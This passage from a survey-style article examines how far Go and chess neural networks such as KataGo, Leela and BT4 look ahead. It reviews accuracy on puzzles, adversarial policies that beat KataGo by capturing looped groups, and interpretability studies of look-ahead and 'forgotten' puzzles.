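With four choices, KataGo's accuracy on this single-move test falls by 39 points from the easy problems to the hard ones. Length may not explain the whole drop, because Bai and colleagues also graded the problems by the rank of player they suit and by the number of plausible wrong moves. They also drew some of the wrong choices from moves that KataGo and the plain search had considered while the test was being built, which may have made the choices especially difficult for KataGo.

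When any move is allowed, accuracy declines by only about 7 points, which is within the margin of error for groups of this size. On easy problems, KataGo finds the answer 97% of the time when it has four choices but, surprisingly, only 49% of the time when it can play anywhere. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than KataGo on the same open test, at 65%, but well below it with four choices, at 80%.

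Part of the explanation is probably that KataGo is trained to win the whole game, and nothing in the position indicates that the question is about one particular group. If another part of the board seems more valuable, it will play there. Bai and colleagues observed this behaviour in Logos, a language model trained on KataGo's games, but they did not examine KataGo's wrong answers in the same way. If KataGo also often played elsewhere, the nearly flat results in the open test would be weak evidence of how well it reads longer problems.

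Most of KataGo's success must come from its network, because the plain search did much worse with the same number of visits. But the test doesn't measure the raw network's accuracy, because the network also evaluated up to 200 later positions in each problem.

### KataGo's network against exact endgame solutions

Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo without search in *Analysing KATAGO*, but on endgame puzzles rather than life-and-death problems. In these puzzles, most of the board is settled and the players compete for the last few points in several small areas. An exact solver can solve them by analysing each area separately and combining the results. Some solutions are more than 60 moves long.

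The 22 hardest puzzles came from a book on the mathematics of Go. In each, White must play perfectly to win by half a point. Husna and Müller also used a version of each puzzle with the areas more clearly separated. A third set contained 126 positions that arose as the solver played some of these puzzles to the end, and a fourth contained 371 positions from simplified versions of one puzzle. Husna and Müller tested a small, weak KataGo network and a much stronger one, and counted a move as correct if it preserved the best result.

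| Positions | Weak, policy method | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, policy method | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles (22) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Separated puzzles (22) | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play (126) | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified puzzles (371) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A better network helped more than a small search did. On both sets of difficult puzzles, the strong network without search beat the weak network with 100 visits by at least 14 points. Each set has only 22 puzzles, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

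Accuracy is much higher in the third set, where many positions come from late in a puzzle and have fewer moves left to play. The shorter solutions may explain this, but so may the number of correct moves. Husna and Müller note that many positions in the last two sets have between four and ten winning moves, while the difficult puzzles have only one or two. They do not report accuracy by the number of moves remaining.

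The strong network also scores lower under a stricter standard. In 345 positions from the simplified puzzles, one kind of move was locally better than all others. The strong policy head chose a move that preserved the best result in all 345, but it chose the best local move in only 72.8%. The two scores differ because a slightly inferior move is often good enough to win.

Winning a whole endgame was harder than choosing one correct move because, as in whole-puzzle scoring in chess, a single later mistake is enough to lose. With 100 visits, the strong network found a correct move in 98.3% of the 126 positions. Even with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of the games it played from those positions against the exact solver.

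More search did not always help. When Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. In one of the original puzzles, only K1 wins, but the program failed to find it even with more than 200,000 visits and rated every move as more likely to lose than to win.

Many mistakes occurred in puzzles with long corridors, narrow strips of territory that the players fill in from one end. Several corridors can have almost the same value, and the order in which the players enter them decides the game. The network often played a simple capture worth slightly less. Each corridor is simple by itself, and the 60-move solution consists mostly of short sequences that do not affect one another, so such errors may come from misjudging small differences in value rather than from failing to look far enough ahead.

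## Why does KataGo misread groups that form a loop?

KataGo makes mistakes on short problems as well as long ones. It misjudges positions in which the opponent can capture a large group within a few plies if its stones form a closed loop. Novices can usually defend such groups, but KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

### Surrounding and capturing a loop

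A cyclic group is a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop around other stones. For example, Black might enclose a few white stones in a ring of black stones, and White might then surround that ring from outside.

White captures the ring by filling its last liberty, as with any other group, because the rules of Go don't distinguish groups by shape. Black can usually defend easily by capturing the white stones inside first, which opens up space for the ring to live. Black can also capture some of the white stones outside or connect the ring to another black group.

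The fight is often a race to fill liberties. In the simplest race, neither group has eyes and they share no liberties. If one group has five liberties and the other has three, the player with five can ignore two of the opponent's moves and still capture first, but loses the race by ignoring a third. A player who overestimates a group's liberties will therefore respond too late.

### An opponent that trained only to beat KataGo

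In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed during their games, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. Whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it drew a move from KataGo's policy head. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights.

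The adversary started from random play, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones. The first successful adversary exploited KataGo's passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo's raw network often passed while it was behind under the rules in use. It lost 247 of 250 sampled games this way. After its last move in every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, although it was about to lose by 86 points on average.

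A small search of 32 visits stopped this attack, and so did a rule against early passing. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against a version of KataGo with that rule, and it learned to capture loops. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows how often this adversary beat the version of KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
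|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

The adversary plays badly. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and amateurs beat it. But people can copy its method. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a professional beat anyone.

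In one typical game, KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and put its winning chances above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with a loop of stones, and from move 74 the adversary spent more than 100 moves slowly surrounding the loop. KataGo could still have saved the loop until the adversary played move 189. According to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move.

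### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post. Information spreads through a convolutional network only from neighbour to neighbour, so he suggests that the network counts liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone in one direction and adding each stone's own liberties.

A simplified version shows where this goes wrong. Number the stones of a group from left to right, and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. Assume that no two stones touch the same liberty. If $r_i(t)$ is the count that has reached stone $i$ from the left after $t$ steps, starting from zero, then

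$$r_i(t+1) = \ell_{i-1} + r_{i-1}(t)$$

In a straight line of stones, the liberty count from each direction stops growing once it reaches the end of the line. A stone can then add both counts to its own liberties to get the correct total. A ring of $n$ stones has no end, so the count keeps growing. The count from the left already includes every liberty once after $n$ steps, and twice after $2n$ steps.

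In a ring of 20 stones with five liberties, a stone with no liberties of its own has received a count of 10 from each direction after 40 steps, so its total is 20 instead of 5. A network that relied on this total would treat the ring as safe when it was about to lose a race.

Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, adds that the network may count eyes in the same way. This would be a more damaging mistake because, as a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out, groups with two or more eyes almost always live in the training games, whatever surrounds them. A group with many liberties can still die if the groups around it are safe.

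Miscounted eyes would also fit the late change in KataGo's evaluation better than miscounted liberties would. KataGo's inputs already mark groups with one, two or three liberties, so a miscount of liberties alone does not easily explain confidence that lasts until the move before a capture.

Wu thinks training gave the network little reason to learn a better method. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and a few layers can recognize the whole shape at once. He estimates that large loops not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games.

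Another commenter doubted that miscounting was the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems where a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo fails only when there is a large loop. When he edited problem positions to break the loop but kept the inside stones surrounded, the misjudgment disappeared. He also found the same weakness in three other Go networks, including ELF OpenGo. He was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right.

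### A difference at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also compared nearly identical positions with and without a loop. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone breaks the loop. The change does not affect any group's liberties, which groups are alive, or the best next moves, and it changes the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluate the two positions very differently without search.

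The researchers then looked for where the network's internal values for the two positions diverge. Each of the network's roughly 40 layers produces 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, and the researchers found no comparable difference in earlier layers.

The same channels stood out in a comparison between the original network and a later version that had trained on loops. Moving one stone in a control position, where the loop was already broken, caused no unusual change in these channels. They therefore seem to respond to the loop itself.

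This fits Wu's explanation but does not confirm that the network is counting anything. The original and retrained networks start to differ noticeably around layer 21, so layer 26 may reflect the misjudgment rather than cause it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing the channels would change the network's evaluation.

### Retraining on loops

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of games started from hand-picked positions with loops. These included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes.

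The original adversary had won all 50 games against the last 60-block network from before this change, even with KataGo using 200 visits. By May 2023, the adversary won only 5.9% of 2,000 games against a newer 60-block network without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits. The two KataGo networks had the same architecture, so the first one's failure was not due to a fixed limit on what 60 blocks can compute. The newer network may have improved partly by forming fewer dangerous loops, but Wu also saw its evaluations change greatly in positions that already contained them.

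The updated KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks. When Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against it, the adversary began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues did the same with two later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In all the attacks below, the adversary wins by capturing a loop.

| KataGo network | Time training with loops | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, more visits |
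|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |

A different adversary attacked each network, so the rising win rates do not mean that KataGo was getting worse at judging loops. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network makes larger, more oblong loops than the original adversary. Training it took about 9% of the computation used to train that KataGo network.

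Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence. Starting with an older KataGo network, they alternated for nine rounds between training the network against an adversary and training the adversary against the network. With a modest amount of search, the final network usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the network, won 81% of its games when the network used 512 visits.

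The differences between these attacks hardly matter to a person, but in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same research, KataGo's developer explains why they may matter to the network. Loops come in a huge number of combinations of size, eyes, liberties, and the strength of the groups inside and outside them. Ordinary races vary just as much, but KataGo trains on many of them. Too few loops come up for it to learn them separately, and what it learns from ordinary races does not carry over well enough.

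### Transformers and the present state of KataGo

If convolutions caused the problem, a network without them should not have it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a 16-layer transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, on Go entirely through self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits.

The transformer was still vulnerable. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, again by capturing loops. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause and suspect self-play, in which a network meets only opponents that play as it does. Their result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions, but the scarcity of loops in training could affect either kind of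 network.

Attention may still help. Ju and colleagues also tested the two networks from their ladder experiment, ResTNet and the purely convolutional one, on loops. They checked an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, on 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo.

ResTNet's mean squared error on the loops was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. On this scale, a confident wrong answer has an error of 4, and an undecided answer of 0 has an error of 1. ResTNet's average is therefore no better than the score for being undecided everywhere. A network that always answered confidently would have the same average as ResTNet if it were wrong about 27% of the time, and the same average as the convolutional network if it were wrong about 65% of the time.

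These rates are close to the results in actual play. The networks played 30 games against the original adversary from each of 24 positions that already contained a loop. The attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. Since both networks were trained on the same games, the difference probably comes from their design. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, and the KataGo results show that a defence can do much worse against an adversary trained to beat it.

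KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and the project began switching its self-play games to them in August. The site lists a transformer as the strongest reliably rated network. The developers suspect that training problems are still limiting these networks. No one appears to have published a test of the new networks on loops, so the May 2024 network is the latest official one whose weakness on loops has been measured.

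### Is this a failure of depth?

The best evidence that depth matters comes from giving KataGo more search. Wang and colleagues found the last winnable position in each of ten games KataGo had lost. With the original 1,600 visits, it chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

Attacks that work against more search also tend to have a longer delay before the capture. The researchers measured this delay in 25 games that KataGo lost with relatively little search and 25 that it lost with 10 million visits per move. In the first set, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 8.4 in the second. Go players count every stone as a move, so these are plies. The adversary had probably learned to set up captures further in advance.

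Yet in six of the games with less search, the capture came only three plies after the losing move. KataGo found the right move in five of these positions with 500,000 visits or fewer. In the sixth, it still failed with 1 million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million.

The search can miss such short sequences because it relies on the network to select which moves to explore. With 200 legal moves at each turn, there are 8 million possible three-ply sequences, too many to examine with a million visits. If the value head rates KataGo's loop as safe after every attacking move, the search is unlikely to explore the attack further. Once the search reaches the capture, the stones leave the board and the network no longer has to evaluate the loop. In five other positions, from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it did not find a winning move even with a billion visits.

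The pairs of nearly identical positions give more direct evidence against depth as the main cause. Breaking the loop changes the raw network's evaluation even though the groups' liberties and the best next moves stay the same. If the network simply could not look far enough ahead, it should misjudge both positions.

Tseng and colleagues report that human amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the loop. They do not need to read a long sequence to do this, because the stones inside have few liberties and cannot escape.

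The adversaries' networks also suggest that judging loops does not require an especially deep network, since they have only 6 blocks and the original KataGo network they beat has 40. The adversaries use search and sometimes misjudge loops themselves, but they learned enough about loops to capture them regularly.

Another of Tseng and colleagues' attacks, the "gift" attack, can defeat KataGo with a short sequence and no loop. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but it can't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

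A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that the disaster might lie just beyond what the network could predict. KataGo's developer disagreed and called the error a simple blind spot two or three moves deep. When he changed the repetition rule, the network's evaluations of these positions stayed the same. The shape is usually harmless in real games, so the network had probably learned to treat it as harmless everywhere. More search fixes this error more easily than it fixes the misjudgment of loops.

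Depth therefore affects how much search KataGo needs to correct its mistake, but it does not explain why the raw network makes the mistake. A test that sorted Go problems by the number of plies to capture would put some of these positions among the easiest, but that number does not measure how hard it is for a network to judge whether a group is safe. A raw network can fail on a short, simple problem if its usual way of judging groups does not handle the shape of the stones.

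## How many moves ahead can be found inside a chess network?

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a network that found the first move of a long mate had worked out the rest, so several researchers have looked inside Leela networks for information about later moves. They found strong evidence that the solver's second move influences the network's choice of the first, good evidence for the third move in some kinds of puzzle, and weak evidence for the fourth.

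### Three ways to look for a future move

Jenner and colleagues studied a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Every layer updates these lists, partly through attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. The policy head then scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares where those moves start and end.

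In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The network receives only the starting position. Researchers can use three methods to test whether it already contains information about the rook's move.

Probing tests whether the network's internal activity contains information about where White's second move lands. A probe is a small classifier trained on that kind of activity, as Razlighi and colleagues did with their image generator. Here, the probe would have to predict h4. If it succeeds on puzzles outside its training set, the network contains that information.

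Activation patching tests whether the information affects the output. Researchers run the network on the puzzle and on a copy with a small change that spoils the winning move. In this puzzle, the change is on h6, in the file where the rook will give mate. They then rerun the original position, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If replacing the numbers for h4 makes the knight move much less likely, the network's output depended on information stored at h4, even though the knight never goes there.

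Ablation removes part of the network's computation. Each attention head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares, and each weight sets how much information passes from one square to the other. Researchers can zero the weight that carries information from h4 to g6 and see whether the network gives the knight move a lower probability.

For patching and ablation, the usual measure is the drop in the log odds of the correct move. If the network gives the move probability $p$, its log odds are

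$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A drop of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, or from 90% to 67%.

### The solver's second move

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, did not. Leela had to give each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, and the weaker network had to give each of them 10% or less. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's recorded reply at least 50%, which made the line predictable.

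The researchers also used the weaker network to choose the altered positions. They considered a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and picked one that ruined the correct move for Leela but hardly affected the weaker network's choice of move. Patching should then mostly detect information that Leela computes and the weaker network does not.

In the early layers, patching had the largest effect on the altered square, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the policy head reads the move from there. In the layers between, the landing square of the solver's second move was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. When the researchers patched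 the remaining 61 squares one at a time, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the landing square of the solver's second move to that of the first. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together. The head therefore seems to carry information about the second move to the first move's landing square, where the policy head can use it. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so other parts of the network probably do similar work.

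The probe worked like an attention head. Let $h_y$ be the network's numbers for square $y$, and let $t_1$ be the landing square of the first move. The probe gives every square a score

$$s(y) = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})$$

where training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$, and it picks the square with the highest score. A second probe then finds the square the piece comes from. After layer 12, the probe named the landing square of the solver's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

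The comparison shows that the probe could not have worked out the answer by itself, but not how much of the 92% requires look-ahead. This is because a trained network may represent pieces and threats in a way that makes the next move easy to guess, as it often was for Razlighi and colleagues' probes. A probe on the weaker chess network would be a better comparison.

Another ablation suggests that the network also uses information about what follows the solver's second move. The researchers identified 78 of Leela's 360 attention heads as having weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the second move was a rook move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, but left the connection to its starting square intact. This should hide what the rook could do next. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with more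 than three plies. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that hiding the best reply does not make the first move look worse. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, where removing the one weight in L12H12 had a smaller effect than removing all the others.

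Jenner disagrees with p.b., who wrote *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, about whether the chess network searches or recognizes patterns several moves long, but in either case researchers can measure how many moves ahead its computation extends.

### The solver's third and fourth moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer lines in the same network. Cruz reports that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead", but counts each ply as a move. The seventh ply is the solver's fourth move, six plies after the move the network has to choose.

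Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares its successive moves land on. The first landing square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice above is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent captures one of the solver's pieces on the first square and another on the second, and then the solver plays to a third.

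The labels matter because the importance of a future move depends on the moves just before it. In the table, A, B and C are different squares, and each pattern covers a move by the solver, the opponent's reply, and the solver's next move.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching square C |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver plays elsewhere | Strong |
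| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The solver captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

For the solver's second move, patching had the largest effect in 112 puzzles, followed by 123 and then 122 puzzles. The same order held for the third move, whose landing square was important in 11223 puzzles, less so in 11234 puzzles, and hardly at all in 11233 puzzles. The network can therefore use information about the solver's third move, but how much it uses varies greatly between lines of the same length.

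To test the fourth move, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for lines of exactly seven plies and kept 2,200. Patching the landing square of the fourth move had a small effect in most groups of these puzzles, and the order of the three patterns held only partly. Cruz concludes that the fourth move is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Probes gave a similar result. In 1123456 puzzles, their accuracy fell with each later move by the solver, and for the solver's fourth move it was only slightly better than with a randomly initialized network. But accuracy did not always fall with distance. In 12345 puzzles, the opponent's second reply was harder to decode than the solver's third move, which comes one ply later. The probes also found the opponent's first reply with high accuracy, although patching its square had little effect. The network may use information about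 replies in a way that patching one square does not detect.

In the longer 11223 and 11234 puzzles, L12H12 also carries information directly from the landing square of the solver's third move to the landing square of the first. In three groups of seven-ply puzzles, it has a similar but small effect for the fourth move. In most of the other seven-ply groups, it mainly carries information from the second and third moves.

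Cruz suggests that the head responds to the same patterns wherever they occur in a line, which would mean that the network reuses one mechanism for near and distant moves. Several groups of puzzles do not fit this explanation. In the 12334 group, for example, the head should mainly carry information from the third move, but instead carries it from the second.

The head also has more influence in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, has more influence in other puzzles and matters mainly in lines longer than three plies. Even in those lines, L12H17 carries information from the solver's second move back to the first. Evidence about look-ahead in forced mates may therefore not apply to other tactics of the same length.

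### Two lines at once

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one continuation. The test used puzzles with two promising first moves, each followed by a predictable reply and a predictable second move by the solver. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and the moves after it at least 70%. Cruz also excluded checkmates and required the important landing squares to be different. These criteria left 609 of about four million puzzles.

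If the network compares the two lines, damaging its information about one should make it more likely to choose the other. Patching the landing square of one line's first move consistently raised the odds of the other line's first move. Patching the landing square of the solver's second move often had the same effect. The attention head L12H12 appeared to carry information back within each line separately.

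The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and Cruz plots groups of 36 to 111 puzzles. The test also stops at the solver's second move, so it is evidence that the network considers two short lines but does not show how many longer lines it could follow.

### A larger network

Lin and colleagues studied the newer network BT4, which also has 15 layers but uses 1,024 numbers for each square and has 32 attention heads per layer instead of 24. They approximated the two parts of each layer, attention and the processing that follows it, with simpler components called features. Each part has 16,384 features, but only 30 are active on any one square. They removed features one at a time to find those that most affected a move's probability and to trace how those features influenced one another.

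One of their examples is a mate in two that again starts with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook move to h4. Features on g6 represent that the black pawn can capture there, and features on h4 represent the rook's attack. A feature in one of the last layers then carries information about the attack back to g6. This agrees with Jenner and colleagues' account and adds a possible role for the opponent's reply, which they had not found with patching.

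In a harder middlegame position, BT4 assigns 42.7% to moving a knight to e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. The features that support this move include some related to a later queen check on f7 and to a likely black reply. Lin and colleagues chose these positions as illustrations, and the look-ahead they identify covers only a few plies. BT4 solves most mates in four without search, so tracing its features in those puzzles would test more directly how far its look-ahead extends.

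They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by 7% in ordinary positions and by 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. BT4 therefore seems to evaluate different first moves largely in parallel, which fits Cruz's results. However, this measure does not depend on how many plies each evaluation covers.

Monroe and colleagues used a related method on a network that predicts human moves. They found features for tactics such as forks and pins, but left how these features support planning to later work.

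### Why the fourth move is not an established limit

The puzzles in these studies do not fairly represent what the network can do. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved because they knew which line it should be considering in them. This was a sensible way to find look-ahead, but it cannot show how often the network looks ahead or how long a line must be before it starts to fail. Miłosz and colleagues also point out that studies of these networks' internals rely almost entirely on tactical puzzles, so we learn little from them about quieter positions.

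Long puzzles are scarce, so Cruz had to relax the selection rules to find enough. The weaker network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give the opponent's reply a high probability. Leela still had to give each of the first three plies at least 50%, but the rules set no minimum for the solver's third and fourth moves. Some of the seven-ply puzzles may therefore have a first move that is easier to find without looking ahead, or later moves that Leela would miss even after reaching them. Either would weaken the evidence that Leela looks ahead to the fourth move, without showing how far it can look in a puzzle where it would find every move.

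Information that a probe can decode may also have little influence on the move the network chooses. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, probes decoded the solver's second move with up to 79% accuracy in puzzles that the network got wrong.

Patching gives better evidence that the network uses the information, but a square can matter for several reasons. For example, the last move of a combination often lands near the opponent's king, so overwriting that square may disturb the network's assessment of the king's safety as well as any information about the move. The large effect for the solver's second move is hard to explain this way, because Jenner and colleagues compared it with the largest effect among 61 other squares. The small effects for the fourth move are easier to explain this way.

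The methods can also miss look-ahead that exists. Patching reveals only information that differs between the original and altered positions. If the alteration ruins the solver's second move, the network may still store the same information about the fourth in both positions, and patching the fourth move's square will then have no effect. A test of longer look-ahead would need alterations that leave the first few moves intact and ruin only the end of the line.

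The network may also spread the information over several squares or layers, so that changing one of them has little effect. Lin and colleagues found an example in the mate in one that BT4 missed, where features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all carry the information that a bishop protects the mating square. Cutting the connection from the bishop's square in all three layers lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.75% to 23.35%. When the researchers reversed each feature's contribution by subtracting it twice, the probability fell to 0.7%.

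Their own method has a similar limitation. In the main case study, they kept only the 200 most influential features for each move and dropped weak connections between them. This makes the result readable but could remove the faint effects a distant move would have.

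## Do networks find solutions and then reject them?

A network can contain information about a later move without favouring the move that leads to it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a choice of move from every layer of T82, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some layer but not in the output.

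### Reading a move from each layer

The policy head normally takes as input the last layer's output, which is a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. A technique called the logit lens gives it the lists from an earlier layer instead, as if the network ended there. The LessWrong post *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies this technique to Maia 3, another chess network that plays without search.

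The logit lens is simple to use on transformers whose layers only add to the lists, but Leela's layers also rescale them. Each layer has an attention step $A$, which carries information between squares, and a feed-forward step $F$, which processes each square separately. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list that enters layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$h' = N(\alpha h_{\ell-1} + A(h_{\ell-1})) \qquad h_\ell = N(\alpha h' + F(h'))$$

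Here $\alpha$ is about 2.34. The normalization $N$ brings each list to a standard size, then multiplies and shifts its numbers by learned amounts. The policy head was trained on numbers that have gone through all of these rescalings, but numbers taken from an early layer have gone through only a few.

To read a layer, Sandmann and colleagues set $A$ and $F$ to zero in all later layers. They kept the rescaling in those layers but removed the learned shifts. Keeping the shifts changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They did not train a separate decoder for each layer, because such decoders learn to reproduce the final output and would hide the disagreements the researchers were looking for.

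As with probes, information that can be read from a layer may not affect the output. In a language model studied in *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), the other speaker's level of expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing the model's activity there had no effect on its output.

### Strength and accuracy by layer

The readings are good enough to play chess. Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament in which each layer was a separate player that made the layer's top-choice moves. The games started from 200 openings, played with both colours. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so layer 14 gives the normal output.

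| Layer | Input | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

The rating rises quickly up to layer 5, gains only 89 points over the next five layers, and then gains almost 1,200 over the last four. When each layer played on Lichess, the last layers again made the largest difference.

Accuracy on the shared 10,000 puzzles fell as puzzle rating rose, at every layer examined. The last layers helped most on the hardest puzzles, where they raised accuracy more than 20 times as fast per layer as the middle layers did.

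The network's favoured move can change several times from layer to layer. In one mate in two that the network solves, the solution is a Black knight sacrifice on g3. Captures lead after layer 0, and the knight move first leads at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A losing queen check leads at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move leads at layer 12. The knight move's final probability is 87.5%.

### Forgotten puzzles

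A forgotten puzzle is one that the network solves at an intermediate layer but not in its output. Sandmann and colleagues collected these puzzles by filtering about 900,000 Lichess puzzles with rules modelled on those of Jenner and colleagues.

- The solution lasts at least three plies, which excludes mates in one.
- A much weaker network gives the first move less than 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%.
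- Leela gives each of the solver's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves are on the board.
- The correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the last.

This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, the same filters left 23,601 of the puzzles that the network gets right. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks, which have 10 or 15 layers.

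Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. An earlier version of the paper found them in 26.4% of the solved puzzles from the shared set. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two. In 68.3% of all forgotten puzzles, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, such as a retreat.

In one mate in two that the network favors in earlier layers but doesn't play, Black captures on f1 with the queen, White recaptures, and a rook gives mate on d1. The queen capture has the highest probability at every layer from 0 to 13 and reaches 88.3% at layer 12, but it falls to 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the output. The network instead moves the queen back to c8, a losing move whose probability was below 0.2% at every layer up to 12.

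### Look-ahead in the puzzles it gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that look-ahead fails in these positions, by repeating the patching, ablation and probing experiments of Jenner and colleagues. They found similar patterns. Patching the landing square of the solver's second move still made the correct first move less likely, as did cutting the connection in attention head L12H12 that carries information back from that square. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

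The researchers counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if patching that square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use for patching.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head also gives the solver a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But this comparison uses positions one ply ahead, so it does not show that the policy head had the same information.

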